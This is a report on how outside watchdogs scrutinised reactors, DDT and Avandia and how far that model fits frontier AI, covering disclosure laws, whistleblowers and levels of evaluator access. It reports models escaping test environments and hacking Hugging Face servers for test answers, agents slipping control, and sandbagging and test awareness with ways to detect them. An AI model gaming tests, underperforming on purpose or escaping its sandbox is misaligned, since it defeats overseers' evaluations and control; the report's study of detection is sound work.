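# Where outside-watchdog precedents break down for frontier AI

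## What did outside watchdogs rely on in earlier hazardous industries?

An outside watchdog is a person or group that scrutinises an industry without working for it or holding government power over it. In the United States, such watchdogs helped tighten safety rules for nuclear reactors, end most uses of the pesticide DDT and expose the risks of prescription drugs. Most were scientists, doctors or lawyers, and many had little money. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, now have critics too, and some of these critics want to work the same way.

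People worried about advanced AI can either join or found a developer and try to make the technology safer from inside, or press from outside and leave the building of frontier models to others. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the writer Erik Hoel, who argued for outside pressure in 2023. He said AI safety advocates should copy climate activists, whose method he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Akash argues more mildly in *Akash's Shortform*, a series of posts on an online forum, that public criticism of the AI companies is valuable and that too few people offer it, partly because many newcomers to AI safety hope to work for one of those companies later.

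The earlier campaigns relied on evidence and procedure as well as outrage. Critics obtained evidence, often from industry or government files, and took it to a body that had to consider it, such as a licensing board or a court. They then used that body's procedures to trigger a decision the industry could not ignore, such as a new rule or a cancelled registration. Most of the levers in these campaigns (the means by which outsiders can make a company change what it does) relied on a licensing regulator, an agency whose permission a company needs before it may build, run or sell a product.

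### Reactor cooling, 1971–1974

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at a government test site in Idaho ran small-scale tests of an emergency core cooling system, which floods a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes. If the system fails, the fuel can melt. The test core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core.

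The test rig differed from a real reactor in size and design, so the result was far from conclusive. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, handled the result badly. According to the official history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, the AEC tried to keep the tests out of public view and withheld information even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971, the AEC issued interim cooling criteria without first holding a hearing.

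The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) attacked those criteria within weeks. The group was founded in 1969 and had since shrunk to almost nothing. Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the historian Finn Aaserud (1986), in *Henry Kendall*, that by early 1972 only he and Daniel Ford were really keeping it going. Ford was a young economist who had come across the safety problem while studying the costs of pollution.

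Nuclear watchdogs took part through licence hearings. *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, describes how one worked. Boston Edison, which had a permit to build the Pilgrim plant at Plymouth, Massachusetts, applied in January 1970 for a licence to run it and filed a five-volume safety report. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of experts, both reviewed the report and asked for more information. In April 1971 the Commission gave public notice and invited anyone affected to request a hearing. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, did so.

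From there the procedure resembled a trial. The parties were the company, the AEC's staff and the intervenors, outsiders who had joined the case. A board of three presided, with one member chosen for experience of running hearings and the others mainly for technical knowledge. The intervenors had to list their objections in advance. The parties then submitted evidence and cross-examined one another's witnesses, and the transcript and exhibits formed the record on which the board, and later any court, based its decision. The board settled the disputed points and checked that the record supported the rest, but it did not repeat the staff's whole review, so nobody independently rechecked for weaknesses that the intervenors had not raised.

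UCS raised 31 safety objections at Pilgrim, and only one reached a hearing. The board rejected 17 as irrelevant, too general or plainly weak, and UCS dropped three. The board ruled that the other ten challenged the AEC's general rules rather than this plant. Pilgrim got its licence in September 1972 while UCS was still appealing, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the licence.

The AEC had meanwhile moved the argument about cooling into a single national hearing on the rule itself, which opened on 27 January 1972. Four reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities, the AEC's staff and three states took part. So did a coalition of citizens' groups, about sixty of them by the count of Ford and Kendall (1974), in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, for which UCS supplied the technical expertise. The AEC's notice of the final rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, puts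 the hearings at 125 days and more than 22,000 pages of transcript. (The NRC's history says 135 days.)

UCS had no reactor or laboratory and relied on doubts that others had put in writing. In a December 1971 letter, researchers at the government's Oak Ridge laboratory questioned the temperature limit in the interim criteria. An internal AEC memorandum from February 1971 stated that nobody could yet give assurance that emergency water would reach the core in time.

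The coalition also used the hearing to put 86 written questions to the government's own safety advisers. The board allowed only some of them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972) answered 17, and its chairman swore to the answers. The committee conceded that the approved computer models did not always overestimate how hot the fuel would get, and that nobody had quantified the safety margin. It named more than a dozen elements of the models that experiments had not yet shown to be cautious. But it maintained that existing reactors could run without undue risk in the meantime, so both sides could quote its answers.

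The final rule came out in early January 1974. It cut the maximum calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and set a new limit on how far the metal could oxidise. Companies now had to allow for swelling and bursting of the tubes, and for shrinkage of the fuel inside them, which the committee had listed among the improvements it wanted. Plants already licensed had six months to submit new calculations. The NRC's history calls the changes small but important.

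The hearing probably affected the AEC more than it affected the reactors. The agency's own experts had disagreed in public, and the dispute had made front-page headlines. In October 1974 Congress abolished the agency and gave its regulatory work to a separate body. Kendall credits the safety controversy for this. It surely contributed, but the AEC had itself asked for the split, and the energy crisis had made an agency devoted to one technology look out of date.

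Critics who stayed out of the rule hearing lost in court. In 1973 the campaigner Ralph Nader and the group Friends of the Earth sued to shut twenty plants over the same cooling systems. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in *Nader v. Ray* (1973) that they had taken no part in the hearing, and it ruled against them. The D.C. Circuit also ruled against them in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), holding that people who sit out a proceeding cannot later challenge in court the standards it produced.

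### DDT, 1969–1973

The campaign against DDT used a different statute in much the same way. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had drawn public attention to the damage to wildlife in 1962, and scientists had kept publishing on it, but this alone changed little. Under the statute, a company needed a federal registration to sell a pesticide, and a government notice cancelling that registration triggered a formal inquiry into the product's safety.

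In October 1969 the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a small group of scientists and lawyers, asked the Department of Agriculture to issue those notices for DDT. The department cancelled some uses, including those on 50 food crops, but left others alone, and EDF went to court. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus* (January 1971), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Secretary of Agriculture had to issue the notices once he had found "substantial questions" about DDT's safety, which he already had. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had just taken over pesticide regulation, issued them within days, according to EPA's *DDT Regulatory History*.

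After months of evidence, the inquiry's hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney (1972), ruled against EDF and said that DDT's registrations should stand. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, had the final say and overruled Sweeney on 14 June 1972. General use of DDT became illegal in the United States at the end of that year, with exceptions for public health, quarantine, a few minor crops and exports (EPA, *DDT Ban Takes Effect*, 1972). EDF sued again because the order allowed these uses, and the courts closed the matter in December 1973. A month later, the Environmental Law Reporter (1974) described the victory as real and the litigation as an ideal study in the frustrations of opposing a powerful industry.

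### Avandia, 2007

In 1999, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved rosiglitazone, a type 2 diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. Diabetes itself raises the risk of heart disease, so a heart attack caused by the drug would look like any other. Only a comparison across many patients could show whether the drug added to the risk, and most of the relevant trials had never been published in a journal.

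The trial results were online anyway, because New York State had sued GlaxoSmithKline over a different drug, an antidepressant, and the 2004 settlement required the company to post its trial results on a public website (Medical Xpress, 2010). *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007), by two Cleveland Clinic researchers, drew on that site, the FDA's website and the published literature. The researchers screened 116 trials and pooled the 42 that met their criteria. Of these, 35 came from the company's registry, and 26 of the 35 were unpublished.

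In their paper, published on 21 May 2007, the odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher in patients on the drug than in the comparison groups. Kazi (2007), in *Rosiglitazone and implications for pharmacovigilance*, gives the statistical range as 3 to 98 percent higher. The estimate for deaths from heart disease was 64 percent higher, but the range ran from 2 percent lower to 174 percent higher, so chance remained a possible explanation. MDedge reported a statement from GlaxoSmithKline, which said that it "strongly disagrees" and called the evidence incomplete and the method limited. Nissen and Wolski had already acknowledged these limits. They had only summary results, not individual patients' records, and they asked for a fuller study.

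The FDA acted within months. In November 2007 it added its most prominent type of warning to Avandia's label, and the next year it told makers of new diabetes drugs to show that their products did not raise heart risk unacceptably. In 2010 it sharply restricted Avandia, and European regulators suspended sales. In 2013 the FDA lifted most of the restrictions after a re-examination of a large trial did not confirm the added risk of heart attack. The reanalysis clearly prompted the FDA to act in 2007, but it is much less clear whether it was right about the drug.

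### The conditions behind these results

Eight conditions helped the critics in at least one of these cases.

| Condition | Reactor cooling | DDT | Avandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtainable documents | Partly; the AEC resisted | Yes; published science and official findings | Yes; a settlement had put trial results online |
| A product outsiders could study | No; they relied on government tests | Yes; in wildlife and soil | Only through the company's trials |
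| Affordable research | Yes; two people led the technical case | Yes | Yes; a reanalysis of existing results |
| Slow product cycle | Yes; Pilgrim took about five years to license | Yes; nearly three decades of use | Yes; eight years on the market |
| Countable harm | No; the accident had not happened | Yes, in wildlife | Yes, once pooled |
| Freedom to publish | Yes for UCS; less so for government researchers | Yes | Yes |
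| A formal venue | Yes | Yes, after a court order | No hearing as of right |
| A liable defendant | Played no part | Played no part; EDF sued the government | Indirectly; a lawsuit produced the data |

No case had all eight. The most striking example is the reactor critics, who won a stricter rule without an accident to point to or any means of testing a reactor themselves. They argued from gaps in the government's calculations, at a time when estimates of the chance of a serious reactor accident were in dispute. EDF succeeded without making any manufacturer pay damages; damages mattered far more in the tobacco lawsuits. Nissen and Wolski had no right to a hearing, but they published in a leading medical journal, and the FDA had the power to act on their findings.

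In all three cases, critics could get evidence that the industry or its regulator had produced or accepted, and a public agency could tighten or withdraw a permission it controlled. The other conditions seem to have been helpful rather than essential, and some could substitute for others. For the 1964 US Surgeon General's report on smoking, for example, a panel of experts did work that individual critics did elsewhere. Three cases can't prove much about which conditions are necessary, however, especially since all three are American and the critics won at least something in each. Campaigns that failed because one condition was missing would be more informative, but they are harder to find.

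### How companies build and release frontier AI

A frontier AI model begins as a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous quantity of adjustable numbers, called weights. At the start the weights are random and the network is useless. The developer feeds it training data, which includes a large share of the public internet along with books, code, images and material the developer has bought or generated. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. This stage takes many thousands of specialised chips weeks or months.

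The developer then trains the text predictor further to make it a useful assistant, using examples of good answers, ratings by people or other models, and tasks with checkable solutions, such as programming problems. The resulting behaviour comes from the model's weights, which researchers can so far interpret only in part. Engineers don't write it line by line. Anyone who holds the weights can run, study and alter the model.

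Before release, the developer's staff test what the model can do and how it behaves. For example, they check whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and they try to get around its safeguards. Some developers also invite outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, to test their models or check their safety claims. The developer usually publishes the results it chooses to share in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and tests.

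Developers release models in two main ways. Most of the strongest models stay on the developer's computers, and customers send questions and receive answers over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. A company can also use a model itself before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment.

Few companies build frontier AI models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as the developers whose next models government institutes would evaluate. The models it lists are out of date, but all four companies are still leading developers. Several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, also build highly capable models and have released the weights of many of them.

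Because the companies are few and their models change often, some policy researchers doubt that the model is the right thing to regulate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published a proposal to regulate mainly large developers as organisations, with less emphasis on particular models or uses. In all three of the older cases, by contrast, the law let critics contest decisions about specific products, namely a reactor's licence, a pesticide's registration or a drug's approval.

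## What can outsiders read when there is no regulator's file?

Critics of the Pilgrim reactor could start from its licensing file, which held Boston Edison's safety report and the company's answers to questions from the AEC's staff and advisers. The public could read most of the file, although reactor manufacturers could ask the AEC to withhold commercially sensitive details.

This helped small groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists. The law required the company to set out its case for safety and satisfy the agency before it could run the plant. Engineers outside the company had also written down their doubts, so critics did not have to find every weakness themselves. The file had gaps (the AEC tried to keep the Idaho cooling tests out of view), but critics knew it existed and had a right to ask for it.

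No American agency licenses frontier AI models, and nobody compiles a file like this on them. Outsiders have to piece one together from documents that developers produce by habit or under several new laws.

The most important of these laws so far is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires much the same documents, according to *Connecticut’s AI legislation*, a comparison of the state acts by the law firm Davis Polk. In Europe, most of the leading Western developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps them show compliance with the EU's AI Act, but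 Meta refused to sign.

| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it | Does the public see it? | What may stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California) | Developer | Nobody in advance; the attorney general can sue later | Yes | Trade secrets; security details |
| System card (California) | Developer | Nobody in advance; the attorney general can sue later | Yes | Trade secrets; security details |
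| Summary of risks from internal deployment (California) | Developer | Office of Emergency Services receives it | No | All of it |
| Critical incident report (California) | Developer, or a member of the public | Office of Emergency Services | Only in an anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | The report itself |
| Model report (EU) | Developer | The Commission's AI Office | At most a summary | Commercial and security details |
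| Government test records | Government testers | The agency itself | On request, with exemptions | Trade secrets; confidential business information; classified material |
| Whistleblower report to the state (California) | Employee | Attorney general | Only in an anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | The report itself |
| Stock-market filing (US) | Company | Securities regulator's staff; auditors for the accounts | Yes | Some terms of attached contracts |

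### What developers publish

A safety framework is a company's own account of how it will find and control severe risks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the security of the model's weights and the risks of internal deployment.

The law sets no maximum acceptable risk. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and it can weaken them later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A critic can therefore hold a company to its own promises but not to a legal minimum. At Pilgrim, critics at least had the AEC's general rules, which applied to every reactor.

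When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report, which can be part of the system card. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of third-party evaluators. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The report does not have to cover smaller harms.

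Developers may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This is a decent safeguard if the attorney general later investigates, but it does little for an outside group, which cannot demand the full text or appeal a redaction.

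Illinois went further when its legislature passed a bill requiring independent audits of developers' safety practices, the first such rule in the country according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). By October, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, counted Illinois among the states that had enacted frontier AI laws. An auditor's report may be the closest equivalent yet to the AEC staff's written questions, but its use to critics will depend on how much of it they can read.

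### What only officials read

SB 53 requires developers to send two kinds of document to California's Office of Emergency Services, and exempts both from the state's public-records law. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, a large developer sends a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The legislature's stated reason for the exemption was that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

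The definition of an incident is narrow. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the news site Mission Local, reported that about 700 AI agents took part. A senior official at the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

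The law lists four kinds of incident. The first two, tampering with or stealing a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that the first three did not fit the Hugging Face attack and doubted whether the fourth did.

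The public learned about the attack because OpenAI and a group of outside investigators published details. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, and these did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If the law had applied, it would have produced only a confidential report and, from January 2027, an anonymised entry in a yearly summary.

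OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing. The head of a smaller AI company warned that the cost could also shield OpenAI from competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) concluded that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

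The EU Code requires the document that most resembles a reactor's safety analysis. For each model that could pose a large-scale risk, a signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The report must describe the model's risks, tests and safeguards, and explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Unlike the critics at Pilgrim, outsiders have no right to read it. Signatories need to publish only a summary, and only if it would help others assess or reduce the risks. EU rules on access to documents contain an exception for commercial interests.

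Government testing bodies also hold useful material. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute both belong to departments that must answer freedom-of-information requests. But the American law exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, an agency using the exemption no longer has to show that disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm. It usually only has to show that the company keeps the information private and gave it to the government on a promise of privacy. British officials can also withhold commercially sensitive information, though they generally have to weigh the public interest in releasing it.

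Some of the American material is also classified. Faegre Drinker reports that a June 2026 executive order created a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" for cybersecurity purposes. For now, anyone who sends a request to either country's testers will probably get letters and policies more easily than test results.

### Employees and investors

Some of the best evidence against the AEC came from government researchers and staff who had put their doubts in writing. Employees of AI companies could provide similar evidence, and new laws protect some of them.

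SB 53 bars developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

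But covered employees are only those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the group. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. This could leave a gap, since dangerous conduct at an AI company may well be legal.

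The protected reporting routes also bypass outside watchdogs. Under SB 53, the employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The law does not mention journalists or campaign groups, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), in force since October, has similar rules and gives large developers until January 2027 to set up an anonymous channel. Its maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though the state can also seek a court order against the company. Connecticut does not require public safety reports. New York's RAISE Act requires safety frameworks but has no comparable protection for whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping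 AI Law* (2026).

Stock-market filings are more open. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe its finances, who controls it, its important contracts and the main risks to its business. Securities and Exchange Commission staff review the filing, auditors check the accounts, and investors can sue over materially false statements. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, which brought it under these rules. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have made such filings for years.

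These filings are probably a watchdog's most reliable public source on how a developer makes and spends its money, because lying in them can bring severe penalties. They are much less informative about safety. A company has to tell investors about dangers that could hurt the investment, but a short general warning about misuse of its models, without test results, can satisfy that duty.

### Training data and the Transparency Index

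Critics would learn a lot from knowing what a model was trained on. A model trained on the questions from a safety test may pass it without being safe, and one trained on detailed papers about dangerous viruses may be easier to misuse. A separate California law has required developers to publish documentation about their training data since January 2026, and EU law requires a public summary. Both laws accept broad descriptions, so outsiders still cannot check whether a particular book or test was in the data.

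*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published by a team led from Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal, with one point for each item of information disclosed. The items cover 15 areas, including how a company acquired its data, who can access its model and how it monitors the model after release.

The average score on Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models and what effects the models have. Companies had also scored poorly on data in 2023 and 2024, according to the project's website.

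The fall in the average probably overstates the change, because the 2025 edition added questions about data, use and monitoring and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Changes in rank among the six companies scored in all three editions are better evidence, since every company is scored on the same questions in a given year. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta fell from first to fifth and OpenAI from second to sixth, while AI21 and Anthropic rose to the top two places. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a developer is careful, because the Index measures what companies disclose, not how safe their models are.

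If a company doesn't disclose how much computing power it used to train a model, outsiders may also be unable to tell whether SB 53 covers that model, because the law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The legislature seems to have foreseen this, since it requires a state department to recommend by January 2027 whether to update the law's definition, and to consider whether people outside the company can verify who is covered.

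### When a watchdog checked the papers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, compares what OpenAI promised in its frameworks with what it reports in its system cards. It has used these documents much as a critic would use a licensing file.

The Midas Project's first allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". At that level, OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

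OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed this model could not, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led public rankings for independent work.

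The dispute began over the wording of a public document but came to depend on a technical question, and OpenAI held most of the evidence on it. If this had been a reactor hearing, the critics could have cross-examined OpenAI's experts. Instead, they could only appeal to the attorney general, the only official who can seek penalties under SB 53, which can reach $1 million per violation. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

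### What the papers show about one model

The second allegation covers OpenAI's releases from June to September 2026, the last of which was GPT-6 Astra. In May, OpenAI had published a new *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties. Nolan and Forlini report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that the framework commits the company to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for these releases gave no tiers.

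From public papers and press reports, a critic of Astra could establish that:

- OpenAI rated it "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, which means that it can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself.
- OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security in place.
- The system card lacked the four risk tiers. The Midas Project adds that the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI did apply, has no assessment of loss of control.

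The critic could not establish:

- Whether OpenAI had assessed the risk of losing control of Astra and kept the result private.
- What OpenAI told California about its internal use of the model, or the EU's AI Office about its risks. The four categories match those in the EU Code, so the missing tiers may be in a report that the public cannot read.
- Whether OpenAI's tests were good enough to find the dangers they looked for.
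- Exactly what the training data contained.

The missing tiers make a fairly strong legal case. If OpenAI never assigned them, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assigned them but left them out, it seems to have broken the duty to publish a summary of its assessments, at least for the risks that SB 53 covers. OpenAI says it is confident it complied. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements, so a court might have to decide which of the two binds the company. Either way, the papers are much better evidence about missing paperwork than about whether Astra is dangerous.

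Neither allegation appears to have led to a penalty so far. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over the Hugging Face attack and other escapes. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition and does not mention the missing tiers. The complaint does give outsiders something new to read, an allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

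### Are there good reasons for the secrecy?

Developers can give three main reasons for withholding information, and each is stronger for some documents than for others.

Security is a good reason to hide how a company guards its weights or the details of an unfixed software flaw, but a poor reason to hide a risk tier. OpenAI publicly said that Astra had reached its highest level for cyberattacks, and publishing a number from one to three for loss of control would hardly help an attacker more than that disclosure. Security also can't justify withholding every incident report forever, because most of the danger in publishing a flaw goes away once it is fixed.

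Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. A rival could save a lot of money by learning how a company filtered its data or arranged its training. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM is not competing to build the most capable models, so it has less to lose. OpenAI and Meta are better comparisons. Both ranked near the top in 2023, which suggests their later secrecy was at least partly a choice. A company that releases a model's weights may still withhold other information. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, an open-weight model.

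Copyright gives companies a strong private reason to say little about training data, because a list of the books a model learned from could become evidence in a lawsuit. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and much of what the public knows about those downloads came from the case. The public has little reason to accept this secrecy, since it protects the company mainly from people who may have a valid claim. SB 53 does not list fear of lawsuits as a ground for redaction, but it does not require developers to publish their training data.

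## How far does outside testing depend on the developer's permission?

A critic of the tobacco industry could buy a packet of cigarettes and analyse the smoke without the manufacturer's consent. Someone who suspected a factory of polluting a river could also take a water sample downstream without the factory's permission.

Outsiders cannot take away a copy of a closed AI model to test, because the developer keeps its weights private. The company can limit the number of questions a tester sends, block some of the answers, change the model without notice or close the tester's account. Outsiders cannot access an unreleased model without the developer's permission, even if the company already uses it for its own work.

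The terms of use may also forbid the test. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review that found none of seven leading developers gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. Their terms did not let researchers trick ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini into ignoring its safeguards (jailbreaking), even to assess a threat to national security. Some companies suspended researchers who reported flaws. Yet many AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

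Outsiders usually need the developer's consent to run a serious test on a closed AI model or to see the company's own test results in full. The reactor critics of the 1970s could not test reactors themselves, but they could use the government's test results and question some of its experts.

### Three levels of access

What evaluators receive with the developer's consent varies widely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it and time to study it, then combines the three into access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

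| Access level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Question the model before release; read its written reasoning; use versions without safety training; switch filters off | Topics in and left out of the training data; the model's standing instructions; its safeguards; brief statements about the company's own tests |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Train the model further on the evaluator's own examples; see how likely the model rated each possible next word | How the company ran its tests; the tools and settings of the released product |
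| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change the model's internal calculations; train it further towards any goal | A detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; rules on staff access |

Even AL1 gives evaluators much more access than a public account does. The EU's Code of Practice tells its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues take it to mean at least AL1 and at least 20 working days of testing, though they acknowledge that others may read the Code differently. They also argue that companies could safely offer AL2 today.

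The terms for levels of access are not settled either. Charnock and colleagues put a model's raw written reasoning in AL1. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) borrow the same three levels but move raw reasoning up to AL2 in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI. A company that announces "black-box testing" could therefore mean testing with or without access to that reasoning.

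### Can a tester tell when a model fails on purpose?

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. It matters because developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 hard questions about dangerous viruses correctly, and a score of 60 would trigger stricter safeguards. The evaluator wants to know whether the model is sandbagging or can't score any higher.

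An evaluator with only a public account can conclude almost nothing from a model's poor test results. The model may not know the answers, its safety training may make it refuse, a filter may block its replies, or it may be deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging"). The model is also already on sale by the time the evaluator can test it.

AL1 lets the evaluator rule out two of these explanations by switching off the filters and testing a version that never learned to refuse. If the score stays at 40, the evaluator can read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A stated plan to fail would be strong evidence of sandbagging. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that several outside testers had direct access to this reasoning and could use it to spot sandbagging.

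But innocent-looking reasoning proves little, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) cites Anthropic's study of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The rate of test awareness was 0.8 percent when measured from the model's written reasoning and 6.5 percent when measured from signals inside the model. A model presumably has to recognise a test before it can fail it on purpose, though it can recognise a test without doing so.

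At AL2, the evaluator can briefly train the model on similar questions with good answers. If the score then jumps to 75, and the examples were too few to teach the missing biology, the model probably already had the ability to answer correctly. The evaluator can also check the word probabilities, which may show that the model assigned the right answer almost as high a probability as the wrong one it gave. If neither method finds evidence of sandbagging, sandbagging becomes less likely, though the extra training may have been too weak to bring out a hidden ability.

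AL3 lets the evaluator look at the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The evaluator can search them for patterns linked to deception or to recognising a test, suppress such a pattern and run the test again. A higher score would be good evidence that the model had held back because it recognised the test.

Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to see how mentions of being tested affected its behaviour. Removing those mentions raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting them lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. o3 therefore behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test, though the experiment measured misbehaviour rather than hidden ability. Ordinary black-box access does not allow testers to edit a model's reasoning in this way.

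AL3 still does not give certainty, because researchers can misread a model's internal patterns. White-box methods also have a short record. They have helped find sandbagging and other hidden behaviour in open-weight models, but according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model by January 2026.

### From testing a model to auditing a company

An evaluator could rule out sandbagging completely and still have tested the wrong model. The company might change a filter the next week, or use a riskier model internally without telling the evaluator. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine the whole company. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions.

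| Level | Typical access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks of black-box testing; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000; possible now |
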